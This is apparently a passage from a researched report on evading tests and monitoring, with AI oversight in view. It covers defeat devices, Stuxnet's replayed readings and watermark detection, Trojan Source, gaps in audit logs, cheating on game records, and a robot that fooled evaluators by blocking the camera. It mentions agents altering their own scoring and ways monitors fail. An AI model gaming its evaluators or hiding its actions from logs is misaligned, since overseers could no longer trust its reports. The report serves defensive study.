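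The total later rose to about 590,000 vehicles, including some with larger engines, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Horn had told Congress that the oldest engines would need new hardware as well as software. He reasoned that if software alone had been enough, the engineers would have made the engines comply from the start. The regulators approved most of the modifications in 2017 and 2018 but rejected one for Passats with manual transmissions.

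### Tests that a manufacturer can't anticipate

A week after the notice, EPA (2015) told all carmakers in a letter that it might look for software like Volkswagen's by testing any vehicle under conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use, in addition to the standard tests. "We are going to be unpredictable," Grundler told Congress. He refused to describe the new tests to manufacturers, saying "They don't need to know" (Good Morning America, *EPA expands emissions testing procedures amid VW scandal*).

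Software can recognize a test only if something distinguishes the test from ordinary use. If regulators test cars on ordinary trips, software that cleans the exhaust during the tests must also clean it for customers. Suppose a regulator chooses test conditions at random, and a car meets the limit in only 20% of the possible conditions. The car has a 20% chance of passing one test, but only a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of passing three independent tests. For the same reason, unannounced checks are useful against AI agents that alter their own scoring.

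Tests need to cover a broad range of conditions. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, Vehicle B's emissions averaged about six times the limit, yet they were below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometers per hour. A regulator who tested the vehicle only under those conditions would have passed it.

Measurements in ordinary use are also harder to interpret. Vehicle A emitted 97% more on one highway run than on another, and the team couldn't tell how much of the difference came from rush-hour traffic and how much from the car periodically burning off soot. An excess of 15 to 35 times is obvious despite such variation, but an excess of 20% might not be. The EPA therefore had good reason to keep its repeatable laboratory test when it added unpredictable ones.

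Before the scandal broke, a European Commission working group was already preparing to make road tests part of the approval of new cars. ICCT (2014) analyzed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, totaling more than 140 hours of driving. Most of the organizations that supplied its European data belonged to that working group.

### When observation hides a fault

A program can also behave differently under test by accident. Measuring a system can change what it does, which engineers call the probe effect. Attaching a meter to an electronic circuit alters it slightly, which can make a sensitive circuit fail or start working. In software, the usual cause is a change in timing.

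Suppose two parts of a program run at the same time, and each adds 1 to a shared count that stands at 10. Each part reads the count, adds 1 and writes the result back, which takes 2 microseconds. If the second part starts 1 microsecond after the first, it reads 10 before the first has written 11. Both write 11, so the program loses one addition. To find the fault, a programmer inserts a line that records when the second part starts. Writing that record takes 50 microseconds, so the second part reads the count after the first has finished. The count then reaches 12, as it should, but the fault returns when the programmer removes the line.

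This program doesn't detect the test, and the log accurately records a run in which the fault didn't occur. Repeating the test with the same logging won't help. Engineers can instead leave the recording code in the finished product, so that customers run the same program they tested. They can also insert delays of varying length, which testers call noise injection. Some delays will hide the fault, but others may make the two parts run close enough together to reveal it.

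## Falsified readings, misleading text and lost events in computer security, 2003 to 2023

In the Volkswagen case, accurate instruments measured cars that were running cleaner than usual. The malware Stuxnet instead falsified the readings, showing a plant's operators normal values while it sabotaged their equipment. Engineers have since developed a way to detect falsified readings. Security researchers have also studied source code that appears on screen differently from how the computer processes it, and audit logs that miss much of what happens.

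### Stuxnet's recorded readings

A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as valves and motors. Operators usually watch the process on screens that get their values from these controllers. The security company Symantec began investigating Stuxnet on July 13, 2010 (*W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, 2010). The 2011 edition of *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* concluded that Stuxnet's purpose was to change the code on such controllers and hide the changes from the operator (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011).

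Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) summarized the finding of Ralph Langner, a German control-system specialist, that the malware contained two separate attacks. The better-known attack changed the speed of the centrifuges that enrich the uranium. The earlier one was about ten times as complex and much stealthier. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) described an early version, built to close valves in the plant, that was already in circulation in November 2007.

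According to Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Stuxnet's valve attack recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and repeated them for as long as the attack lasted. The controller's legitimate program received these values in place of the real ones, so the control room screens showed normal operation and nothing triggered the automatic alarms that used the same values.

Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) points out that Symantec confirmed Stuxnet's use of recorded readings three months after Langner published the finding. Two teams reaching the same conclusion from the code is strong evidence of what Stuxnet could do, but weaker evidence of what operators at Natanz saw on any particular day.

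A pressure gauge with its own connection to the control room would have provided independent capture, since its readings wouldn't have passed through the controller. Software could also have detected the loop by comparing each value with the one 21 seconds earlier, because real sensor noise never repeats exactly for long. That check works only against a repeating recording, but control engineers had already proposed a more general test.

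### A random signal that genuine readings must reflect

In *Secure control against replay attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli (2009) studied an attacker who records a system's sensor readings and plays them back later while interfering with the system. They compared this to intruders who show old footage to the people watching a security camera. The attack works best when the system is in a steady state. Old readings are then statistically identical to true ones, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the system works, as Ahmed et al. (2022) explain in *A practical physical watermarking approach to detect replay attacks*.

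Many control systems already check for faults by predicting each sensor reading from a mathematical model and measuring how far off the prediction is. For one sensor, if *z* is the gap between the observed and predicted values and *σ* is the usual size of that gap (its standard deviation), the test statistic over the last *T* readings is

g = z₁²/σ² + z₂²/σ² + … + z_T²/σ²

With several sensors, each term becomes zᵀP⁻¹z, where *P* is the covariance matrix of the gaps. In normal operation, *g* follows a chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared random errors, so engineers can set an alarm threshold with a known rate of false alarms. On its own, this test doesn't detect a replay of old readings when the system is in a steady state. If the model predicts 70 °C both yesterday and today, yesterday's readings fit as well as today's.

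As a remedy, Mo and Sinopoli proposed having the controller add a small random signal to its commands. The controller knows the signal, so it can predict the signal's effect on the readings. Genuine readings reflect the current signal, whereas a recording reflects an earlier one. Engineers call this physical watermarking.

Suppose a controller keeps a tank at 70 °C and its predictions are usually off by about 0.1 °C. It makes small random changes to the heater's power, each of which shifts the next reading by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The table compares five genuine readings with five from an old recording.

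| Reading | Today's random shift | Predicted (°C) | Genuine (°C) | Gap | Replayed (°C) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | 70.2 | 70.3 | +0.1 | 69.8 | −0.4 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 0.0 | 70.1 | +0.4 |
| 3 | +0.1 | 70.1 | 70.0 | −0.1 | 70.3 | +0.2 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 69.9 | 70.0 | +0.1 | 69.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | +0.3 | 70.3 | 70.2 | −0.1 | 69.9 | −0.4 |

For the genuine readings, the squared gaps add up to 0.04, and dividing by σ² = 0.01 gives *g* = 4. For the replayed readings they add up to 0.52, so *g* = 52. With five readings, normal operation produces a *g* above 15.1 only 1% of the time, so the replay sets off the alarm. The replayed temperatures would look normal to an operator because they are all within 0.3 °C of the target.

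During a replay, each gap contains both the old random shift and the current one. If the shifts have standard deviation *a*, the average squared gap rises from σ² to σ² + 2a². Here it rises from 0.01 to 0.09, and the average value of *g* over five readings rises from 5 to 45. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would then detect about 89% of replays within five readings.

The random signal makes the controller disturb the temperature it is supposed to hold steady. If the usual 0.1 °C errors are real variations in temperature, the signal increases the typical deviation from 0.1 °C to about 0.22 °C. Halving the signal reduces the deviation to 0.14 °C, but the test then catches only about 41% of replays in five readings. Using 20 readings raises the detection rate back to about 90%, but takes four times as long.

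Later work has tried to improve detection while disturbing the system less. Liu, Yan and colleagues treat the choice of signal as an optimization problem in *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks*, and give a procedure for systems whose parameters the engineers don't know. *Optimal Chi-squared Detector of Replay Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) adjusts the statistical shape of the signal to suit the chi-squared test. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control* (2022) designs the controller and the signal together.

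*Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that Mo and Sinopoli's watermarking detector catches attackers who only eavesdrop on the system, but not those who also work out its mathematical model. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues found that passive methods, which analyze a system's readings without disturbing it, can also fail against an adversary who knows the model and has access to some of the system's inputs and outputs.

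Stuxnet ran on the controllers, so generating and checking the random signal there would have offered little protection. Encrypting the connection to a sensor doesn't solve the problem either, because a false reading passes through an encrypted connection unchanged. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) therefore treat securing a control system as a different problem from securing its communication network.

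### Source code that appears in a different order

Many open-source projects rely on volunteers to read proposed changes and reject malicious ones. In *Trojan Source*, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed that what these reviewers see on a screen can differ from what the compiler reads. They traced the problem to Unicode, the standard computers use to encode text. Unicode includes invisible characters that control the direction of writing, because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. In source code, these characters can make the screen show parts of a program in a different order from the stored one. The compiler follows the stored order, so a reviewer can approve a program that does something other than what it appears to do.

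Invisible characters that mislead a reader are a display artifact, and they are much easier to find than Thompson's altered compiler, which left no trace in the source code. The characters are in the stored file, so a simple program can search for them even if a careful human reader can't see them.

TechTarget's *Trojan Source bugs enable 'invisible' source code poisoning* lists the vulnerabilities CVE-2021-42574, which covers reordered text, and CVE-2021-42694, which covers letters from different alphabets that look alike. Two different names in a program can appear identical if, for example, one uses the Latin "a" and the other uses the Cyrillic "a".

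The Trojan Source problem affected nearly every popular programming language, so no single company could fix it. Vumetric's *‘Trojan Source’ Hides Invisible Bugs in Source Code* (2021) reported that the researchers coordinated with 19 organizations before the public announcement, many of which were releasing updates by the time the paper came out. The Cambridge group made the findings public on November 1, 2021, in *Trojan Source*, a post on its blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. The process was unusual enough that Boucher and Anderson published a separate analysis of it the next year. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) cites that analysis in studying how to reach many affected parties at once.

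Programmers who write comments or messages in Arabic or Hebrew have good reasons to use the invisible characters, which is an argument against the simplest repair, banning them. *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* (Boucher and Anderson, 2023) instead recommends that programming languages forbid only comments and quoted text that start a change of direction without ending it, so that the change can't affect the code that follows. It also recommends that editors and code-hosting websites make the characters visible or show a warning.

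Developers made changes of both kinds. GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, began showing a warning above files that contain the direction characters, and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code began highlighting them. The Rust compiler began rejecting them by default in comments and quoted text. GCC, a widely used C and C++ compiler, added a warning that by default covers only changes of direction that never end, much as Boucher and Anderson had suggested.

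Rust's developers also searched every package version in the language's public registry. They found the characters in only five packages, none of which used them maliciously. This suggests that the warnings rarely appear, which matters because people learn to ignore frequent warnings.

A warning helps only people who use software that shows it. A reviewer who reads a change on GitHub sees it, but a colleague who opens the same file in an old terminal program may not. A check in the compiler is more dependable because everyone who builds the program must run it, though a reviewer may have approved the change by then.

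The same problem can affect people who supervise AI agents. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), an analysis of AI coding tools, warns that the command a person approves may differ from the one displayed. Approval windows and transcript viewers need the same visible markings as code editors.

### When a check describes a different action

Even if the text on the screen is accurate, the situation can change between a check and the action it approves. Programs use requests called system calls to ask the operating system to open files, start other programs and send data. Some security tools inspect each request before passing it on to the operating system's kernel. Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes the difficulties of this approach, drawing on his experience with one such tool, Janus.

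The tool and the kernel examine the request at slightly different times. Suppose a program tries to open a file called "report". The tool looks up the name, finds a harmless file and approves the request. If the name refers to another file by the time the kernel looks it up, the kernel opens a file that the tool hasn't checked. This can happen by accident when several programs are renaming or replacing files at once.

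Robert Watson showed in 2007 that several security tools of the time left a gap between checking an action and the kernel carrying it out, and that this gap could affect logs as well as permissions. If a tool writes its log entry from the data it read during the check, the entry may describe one action while the kernel carries out another. The record is then spoofed even though the logging software worked as designed, and a hash chain would not reveal the problem because nobody edited the log afterwards.

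The remedy is to make the check, the log entry and the action use the same information, because even frequent checks leave an interval between the last check and the action. The kernel can copy the details of a request once into memory that the program can't change, and use that copy throughout. It can also postpone the check until it has located the actual file, so that a later change of name makes no difference. In 2004 Garfinkel and two colleagues described a third approach, in which a trusted helper program opens the file and hands the open file to the program that asked for it.

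*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* describes a similar gap in network connections, where a website name can lead to a public address when a coding tool checks it and to a private one when the tool connects. To prevent this, the tool should connect to the address it checked instead of looking up the name again. Likewise, if a person approves a script that an agent wants to run, the executor should run the approved copy, because the file with that name may have changed since.

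### How many events audit systems miss

A log of system calls can fill one of the gaps in an agent's transcript. If a script creates a file and then deletes it, the kernel handles a separate system call for each step. Operating systems have long included tools for recording these calls. The standard one on Linux is the Linux Audit system, which collects records with a program called auditd. These tools can miss events if they aren't configured to record that type of event or if events occur faster than they can record them.

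Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, measured how much attack activity logging rules miss. They collected 164 published demonstrations of attacks on the kernel, extracted the system calls each one used, and compared these with seven sets of logging rules from security standards, a Microsoft product and academic research. The most thorough set covered an average of only 15.4% of the relevant calls. Five of the seven sets would have recorded nothing for more than 40% of the attacks.

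These figures come from comparing lists, so they don't depend on how busy a machine is. They may not represent attacks in general, since 164 published demonstrations are a small and possibly unusual sample. But together the attacks used 146 different system calls, so a short list of rules seems unlikely to cover them all.

To measure the second kind of loss, researchers need to know how many events the logs should contain. In *EAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) used two simple test programs that make a predictable number of system calls, and counted how many of those calls appeared in the logs. In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested logging tools alongside a program that generated events very rapidly. Both groups found heavy losses.

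| Logging tool | Conditions | Events lost |
|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | Simulated mail server | about 66% |
| ProvBPF | Simulated mail server | about 98% |
| Sysdig | Very busy program, 1 processor core | 31–33% |
| Sysdig | Very busy program, 32 cores | 98.5–98.9% |
| LTTng | Very busy program, 1 core | none |
| LTTng | Very busy program, 32 cores | about 60–72% |

Sysdig did worse on the larger machine because 32 cores can generate events at once, but only one thread collects them. When that thread falls behind, it discards events even from programs that were not busy. A large software build could therefore remove traces of an unrelated program that ran during the same minute.

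Even a moderate rate of loss can ruin an investigation that follows a chain of events. If a tool loses 31% of events at random and the investigator needs ten particular ones, the chance that all ten survive is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4%. In practice, losses would tend to come in bursts, so some chains would survive whole and others would disappear entirely.

In Sekar and colleagues' tests, auditd lost no events but slowed the test programs to between a fifth and an eighth of their normal speed. Jiang and colleagues, however, found that it dropped nearly all events once their busy program reached 1% of its top speed. The difference probably comes partly from configuration, because a logging tool with a full queue can either make programs wait or discard events. An administrator who wants a complete log should check which one a machine does, preferably by running a program with a known number of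 events and counting the log entries.

### Redesigns and what they cost

In *CUSTOS*, Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) concentrated on detecting when someone deletes a log entry before it reaches a safe place. Their system, Custos, builds on hashes like those in earlier tamper-evident logs, but keeps the secret key in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system. Because signing every entry would be slow, Custos only updates a hash for each event and produces a signature when another computer requests an audit of the log. It could handle more than a million events a second, compared with at most 1,266 for an earlier enclave-based design on the same hardware.

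The computers in a Custos network audit one another. In a test with 100 machines, each sent four audit requests every ten seconds, and 98.4% of the time a machine received its next request within ten seconds of the last. The longest wait was 28 seconds. The researchers also replayed the record of a realistic break-in in which the intruder gained full control and then erased the logs. The last two seconds of entries before the takeover were lost, but the next audit revealed the tampering three seconds later. Earlier entries survived because other machines had copies.

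With Custos, an investigator still lacks the missing entries, which may be the most useful ones. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado (2022), in *HARDLOG*, tried to prevent this loss. HardLog sends log entries to a separate device, built from $120 of parts, that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. Before the computer carries out any of 11 especially important system calls, such as starting a program or changing permissions, HardLog sends all waiting entries to the device. It sends entries for 33 more common calls within 15 milliseconds. If its buffer fills, it pauses the programs instead of dropping events.

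Gandhi and colleagues argued that 15 milliseconds was still too long, because a simple test on their own computer altered stored data in about 5 milliseconds. HardLog also ignored most types of system call. Their alternative, OmniLog, records every type. Before each call goes ahead, OmniLog copies its entry into memory that the operating system can't reach. It can write the entries to a disk later. This works partly because the entries are small, averaging 56 bytes in a test with the data-storage program Memcached, compared with 335 for auditd.

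OmniLog slowed eight common applications by an average of 3.2% on one type of processor and 3.6% on another, compared with 29.3% and 28.7% when auditd recorded the same system calls. The database program SQLite, which makes far more system calls than the others, slowed down considerably more. Its log also grew to 5.9 GiB in a test where a typical academic set of rules produced 11 MiB, because those rules ignored most of SQLite's reads and writes.

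In Jiang and colleagues' system, NoDrop, each thread of a program processes its own log entries in its own share of the computer's time, instead of relying on a shared collector. A program that generates a flood of events therefore slows itself down but can't crowd out other programs' records. NoDrop lost no events in any of the tests, including those in which Sysdig lost almost all events.

HardLog needs an extra device, OmniLog needs particular processor features, and both require changes to the operating system. Sekar and colleagues built eAudit on a facility that recent versions of Linux already include, so it needs no special hardware or changes to the operating system. It lost no events under loads at which the best earlier systems lost more than 90%.

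However, Mishra and Sekar later found in *Sealing the Window* that eAudit could hold entries in memory for several seconds when a computer was nearly idle, leaving them open to deletion. The original tests had used busy machines, where entries left memory quickly. Their improved version, WinSeal, sends entries to a remote server within 0.7 to 5 milliseconds on average. It also numbers the entries so an auditor can verify the rest of the log when a few are missing.

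| System | Main change | Reported slowdown | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custos (2020) | Enclave and mutual audits | 2–7% | Ordinary auditd |
| HardLog (2022) | Separate storage device | 6.3% | No logging |
| OmniLog (2023) | Protected memory, all system calls | 3.2–3.6% | No logging |
| NoDrop (2023) | Each thread handles its own entries | 6.58% | No logging |
| eAudit (2024) | Smaller entries, better buffers | 4.5% | No logging |
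| WinSeal | Faster transfer to a remote server | 9.5%, or 15% with tamper detection | No logging |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the researchers used different programs and computers, and the systems don't record the same events. The figure for Custos also excludes the overhead of auditd itself. Still, the figures suggest that a computer can keep a nearly complete record of its system calls while slowing most workloads by roughly 3% to 15%, which seems reasonable on a machine where an AI agent works unattended.

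Like Schneier and Kelsey's method, all of these systems protect only entries written before someone takes control of the machine. Anyone who gives an agent administrator rights on its machine therefore can't rely on that machine's log alone, even if every entry reaches safe storage within a millisecond.

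## Video game records and the evidence behind them, 2018 to 2024

People who judge video game records often weren't there when the player set them, so they rely on a recording that the player sends in from a machine the judges don't control. Two public disputes depended on what such recordings could prove, one over videotapes of the arcade game Donkey Kong and the other over files of steering inputs from the racing game Trackmania.

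### Three Donkey Kong scores

Twin Galaxies has kept lists of high scores since the 1980s, and Guinness World Records has relied on them. Billy Mitchell, one of Twin Galaxies' best-known players, held records in Pac-Man and Donkey Kong. The California Court of Appeal's *Mitchell v. Twin Galaxies, LLC* (2021) lists the three Donkey Kong scores in dispute: 1,047,200 points in December 2004, 1,050,200 in July 2007 and 1,062,800 in July 2010.

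Mitchell had submitted the scores as played on original arcade hardware. Twin Galaxies keeps a separate list for scores set on an emulator, a program that imitates an old machine's circuits on an ordinary computer. The best-known arcade emulator is MAME. The distinction matters because an emulator can make it easy to combine pieces of several attempts into one good game.

In February 2018 the player Jeremy Young argued that original hardware could not have produced certain images on Mitchell's tapes. The Donkey Kong Forum, a players' website with its own list of scores, removed Mitchell's score of 1,062,800. Young told Engadget (2018) that Mitchell stayed on the list with 933,900, a score he had set in public "with more credible circumstances".

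### How the machine draws a new stage

When a stage begins, Donkey Kong draws its girders and ladders over three frames, each lasting about a sixtieth of a second. *New technical analysis confirms the evidence against Billy Mitchell* (Fokkens, 2022) explains why those frames look different in MAME than on original hardware.

In the arcade machine, the processor writes the girders into video memory one after another, in an order fixed by the game's program. Meanwhile, the video circuit reads that memory line by line and sends each line straight to the monitor, scanning from left to right as the player sees it. Each part of the picture therefore shows what the memory held when the scan reached it. MAME 0.115 and earlier versions instead copied the whole video memory to the screen in one step each frame.

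If the scan takes 16 milliseconds to cross the screen and the processor adds a girder after 4, 8 and 12 milliseconds, the two methods produce different pictures from the same memory.

| Part of the screen | When the scan crosses it | Girders shown by a scan | Girders shown by a copy at 16 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left quarter | 0–4 ms | none | 1, 2, 3 |
| Second quarter | 4–8 ms | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Third quarter | 8–12 ms | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
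| Right quarter | 12–16 ms | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The scan shows three partial girders on the right, and the copy shows three whole ones. In the real game the number also differs, with parts of five girders in the first frame from original hardware and three girders in the first frame from MAME. Mitchell's tapes had three, plus a short protruding piece that players call the girder finger.

At first, MAME 0.115 drew that last piece in full, so it didn't match the tapes exactly. It ran the game at 60 frames per second, while the arcade machine runs at about 60.6. When Fokkens set MAME to 60.6, its first frame matched the 2004 and 2007 tapes. He also recorded MAME from a computer onto a video recorder and got an irregular frame like one on the 2004 tape. He attributed the irregular frame to a mismatch between the refresh rates of the computer and the emulator.

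### The 2018 decision

Twin Galaxies ran its own tests, and its owner, Jace Hall, later told the court that his team had repeatedly captured video from an unmodified Donkey Kong board without seeing the three-girder pattern. On April 12, 2018, Twin Galaxies removed all of Mitchell's scores and banned him from its lists. It recognized Steve Wiebe, Mitchell's rival in the documentary *The King of Kong*, as the first player to reach a million points.

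Twin Galaxies' findings were narrower than the penalty. In its decision, reprinted in Total Gaming Network's *King of Nothing*, it concluded that the 2004 and 2007 tapes did not come directly from an original, unmodified board. It didn't have enough evidence to decide on the 2010 score. It also wrote that "we cannot definitively conclude that what is on the tapes is MAME", because it would first have had to rule out every other emulator and visual effects software.

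That caution was justified, because tests of original hardware can show that the tapes didn't come from it but can't identify what made them. Fokkens went further and named MAME, arguing that no other developed emulator for the arcade game existed between 2004 and 2007, though he allowed that another product might have reused MAME's code.

The drawing pattern is evidence only of where the recorded picture came from. It can't show who made a tape, whether Mitchell also reached those scores on a real machine, or whether he was skilled enough to do so.

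### Mitchell's reply

Mitchell denied cheating, telling Old School Gamer Magazine that "everything was done professionally, according to the rules" (Game Informer, *Billy Mitchell Stripped Of All His Scores And Banned By Twin Galaxies*, 2018). He sued Twin Galaxies in 2019, and in *Declaration of William Mitchell* (2020) he accused it of defaming him by stating as fact that he hadn't used original, unmodified hardware.

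Much of his evidence concerned the live games. He said that a senior Nintendo engineer had checked the board before and after the 2007 game, and that the organizers had kept the machine in a locked hotel room. Referees and other witnesses supported his account. The vendor who supplied the machine for the 2010 score attested that its hardware was original.

Mitchell also questioned the tapes. They were copies that didn't show his face or include his voice, and one person who supplied them had written of a "master plan" to "take [Mitchell] down". He added that the version of MAME that shows the girder finger appeared only in 2007, so someone might have altered the 2004 tape.

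The last argument is weak, because Fokkens produced the finger with an older version by changing one setting. He also found the three-girder pattern in a February 2006 MTV interview, where the tape plays in the background. If someone replaced the 2004 recording, they must have done so by then, within about a month of Twin Galaxies verifying the score.

The witnesses' testimony is harder to dismiss, but it covers only which machine Mitchell played and what score they saw. Nobody in the room could have been expected to notice a pattern that lasted a sixtieth of a second. If both the witnesses and the analysts are right, the tape shows a different game from the one the witnesses watched.

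Courthouse News Service reported that David Race, another player, later posted a photograph of Mitchell at the convention beside a cabinet with a tall red joystick instead of the original short black one. If Mitchell set the 2007 record on that cabinet, not all of its controls were original, though a joystick can't change how the board draws girders.

Guinness restored Mitchell's records in June 2020 after its own investigation. In October 2021 the California Court of Appeal let his lawsuit continue and pointed out that Hall had refused to interview witnesses Mitchell suggested. The court did not decide whether the scores were genuine, because at that stage it had to accept Mitchell's evidence as true and ask only whether his claims had "minimal merit".

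### Worn parts and the 2024 settlement

Mitchell and Twin Galaxies settled in January 2024, three months before the trial. Twin Galaxies restored Mitchell's scores to a sealed archive of its lists as they stood in 2014, but not to its current rankings, according to GameSpot's *Twin Galaxies Has Reinstated Billy Mitchell's Donkey Kong Records, Kind Of*. Twin Galaxies' lawyer called the settlement a "business decision" to avoid costs. GamesRadar+'s *Nothing has changed for Billy Mitchell's disputed Donkey Kong scores* reported that Twin Galaxies had not changed its opinion of the scores.

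Twin Galaxies also published an opinion by Michael Zyda, a retired University of Southern California professor hired by Mitchell as an expert. Zyda thought that aging parts, repeated copying of the tapes or electrical interference could have caused the odd images on original hardware. His most specific evidence came from Neil Hernandez, a technician who had repaired an old video converter from Mitchell's garage. After replacing some of the converter's parts, Hernandez saw a girder finger, which disappeared when he replaced the resistors. He put the old resistors back to try to repeat the result, but the converter stopped working.

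*In Response to Dr. Zyda's Technical Analysis* (Fokkens, 2024) argued that the one surviving photograph showed something different from the disputed tapes. Hernandez had photographed a monitor, and a camera can blend several frames into one picture, whereas the tapes recorded the video signal directly. The board also seemed to have been modified to draw the picture upside down, which changes the pattern.

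The board that Mitchell had supposedly used for the first two scores produced the normal arcade pattern when tested in 2018. If aging parts were the explanation, they would have had to cause the fault in 2004 and 2007 but not in 2018.

Fokkens added that an occasional fault should have left some normal screen changes on the tapes, but there were none. If a fault produced the wrong pattern half the time, for example, the chance of seeing it in 20 out of 20 screen changes would be about one in a million (1/2²⁰). A constant fault could explain their absence, but to imitate MAME it would have to store a whole frame and release it at once, and Fokkens found no memory for that in the converter's design.

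Fokkens isn't neutral, since he helps moderate the Donkey Kong Forum and the website that published his work is openly hostile to Mitchell. But anyone with an original board can easily test his central claim by recording the board's output. His explanation of where the pictures on the two tapes came from is much better supported than Zyda's.

### Trackmania's steering inputs

In Trackmania, players race alone against the clock, and the game can save a run as a replay file that contains the player's inputs. In 2021 two community members, known as Wirtual and donadigo, used these files to accuse seven leading players of running the game in slow motion, which gives a driver more time to react. PC Gamer's *Cheating allegations catch up with some of Trackmania's fastest drivers* reported that they had noticed frequent bursts of very fast steering in some replays.

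Donadigo wrote a program to search the replays on TrackMania Exchange, a community website, for such bursts. For comparison, the pair tried to find out how quickly the best players could tap left and right on a keyboard, a controller or a steering wheel. They published their findings on May 20, according to GGRecon's *Did The Biggest TrackMania Streamer Get Caught Cheating?*.

The method works because a replay records taps in game time. If a player taps *f* times per real second with the game at a fraction *s* of normal speed, the replay contains *f*/*s* taps per game second. According to Filipino Boomers (2021), one player admitted to Wirtual that they had used speeds between 40% and 80%. Six real taps per second become 15 in the replay at 40% speed, but 7.5 at 80%. If the fastest honest players can manage 10, the first replay stands out and the second doesn't, so an ordinary-looking replay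 doesn't prove that a run was honest.

Searching a large archive also risks false accusations. Suppose an honest player's run has a 1% chance of containing a suspicious burst. The chance that at least three of the player's 20 runs contain one is then about 0.1%. Three such runs out of 20 are therefore strong evidence against a player already suspected for other reasons. But a search of 10,000 honest players with 20 runs each would flag about ten of them on average. A faulty controller could also produce bursts in many runs, so investigators need to check a suspect's equipment and, if possible, compare the replays with live play.

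Trackmania's developer, Nadeo, then examined 15 years of records, as PC Gamer's *Trackmania dev analyses 15 years' worth of records to root-out the cheaters* reported. In July 2021 Nadeo's Castelnérac announced that the studio would remove the cheated records, most of which belonged to ten accounts. The Nordavind team dropped one of the accused, the popular streamer Riolu. Its player coordinator said in GGRecon's *Nordavind's Bergie* that the evidence and Nadeo's feedback had convinced the team. The admission to Wirtual shows that at least one player slowed the game down, but it isn't evidence against the others.

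### What each kind of record can prove

A video preserves only the picture, so a judge who has only a tape can't examine anything outside the recording. Futuremark's auditors, by contrast, could leave the fixed camera path in 3DMark03 and look around. The Donkey Kong analysts were lucky that a few frames showed a trace of how the machine worked.

An input log lets a judge play the game again. If *x* is the complete state of the game and *u* is the player's input, the game's program computes each new state from the last:

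x_(t+1) = F(x_t, u_t)

A program given the same starting state and inputs always produces the same result. If a player claims 1,050,200 points and rerunning the inputs gives 950,200, the judge can reject the claim without relying on the player's account of the score.

A rerun doesn't show how the inputs were made. In 2016 two scorekeeping organizations, one of them Twin Galaxies, banned a player who had joined separate pieces of play into one seamless input file. Referees caught him because the playback speed varied. Fokkens points out that they could not have discovered the splicing from a video of the same game. A rerun also doesn't show that a Trackmania run was played in slow motion, because the inputs produce the same race time however long the player took to make them.

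Twin Galaxies proposed accepting games from ordinary versions of MAME if the player sent both an input file and a complete video showing their hands and the controls. The file lets a judge check the score, and the video is evidence that a person played the game at normal speed.

The best evidence of the result is the state stored on a server that the player can't alter. This counts as independent capture only if the server computes the state itself. If the server copies a score from the player's computer, the player could have altered the score first.

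### Letting the server decide

In many online games, the player's program sends only inputs, such as "accelerate" or "turn left", and the server applies the rules and computes the official position, score and time. Suppose a car can travel at most 50 meters per second, but an altered program reports that it moved 200 meters in one second. A server that accepts reported positions without checking them will record the 200 meters, while a server that accepts only inputs will move the car at most 50 meters.

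The server also has its own clock, which measures 120 seconds if a player runs a 60-second race at half speed. When the server runs the official race at normal speed, the car keeps moving while the player decides what to do, so slowing the player's own program gives no advantage. A server that only reruns an uploaded input file afterwards can check the result, but not whether the player slowed the game.

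This design costs more, because the operator needs enough computing power to run every game. It also adds a delay, and if a message takes 100 milliseconds to reach the server and return, steering feels sluggish. The player's program therefore usually shows a predicted result immediately and corrects it when the server replies. For a moment, the screen can show a car ahead of a rival when the official state has it behind, and a screenshot taken then would accurately record the display but show the wrong race order.

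A scorer that reruns an AI agent's tests follows the same principle. However, the server verifies only what it computes. It can't detect whether a person or another program chose the inputs, and the official score will include any points the rules award by mistake.

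## Learned behavior that only looked successful, 2017 to 2023

A learning program can produce a result as misleading as a Trackmania replay that hides a player's deliberate slowing of the game, but without planning to mislead anyone. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so if a failed attempt can score as well as a successful one, the program tends to learn first whichever is easier to find by chance.

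### The robot hand

Some tasks, such as a backflip, are easy to judge but hard to define in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained AI systems on such tasks by asking people to compare pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the cycle. The system starts by acting at random, and a person picks which of two clips is closer to the goal. Software then finds a reward function, a formula for rating behavior, that best explains the person's choices. The system practices to raise its rating and requests more comparisons where it is least certain.

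A person taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by making about 900 choices, which took less than an hour. The robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice, so the learned reward function had to stand in for human judgment during nearly all the training.

In another task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but instead it held its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators estimate depth.

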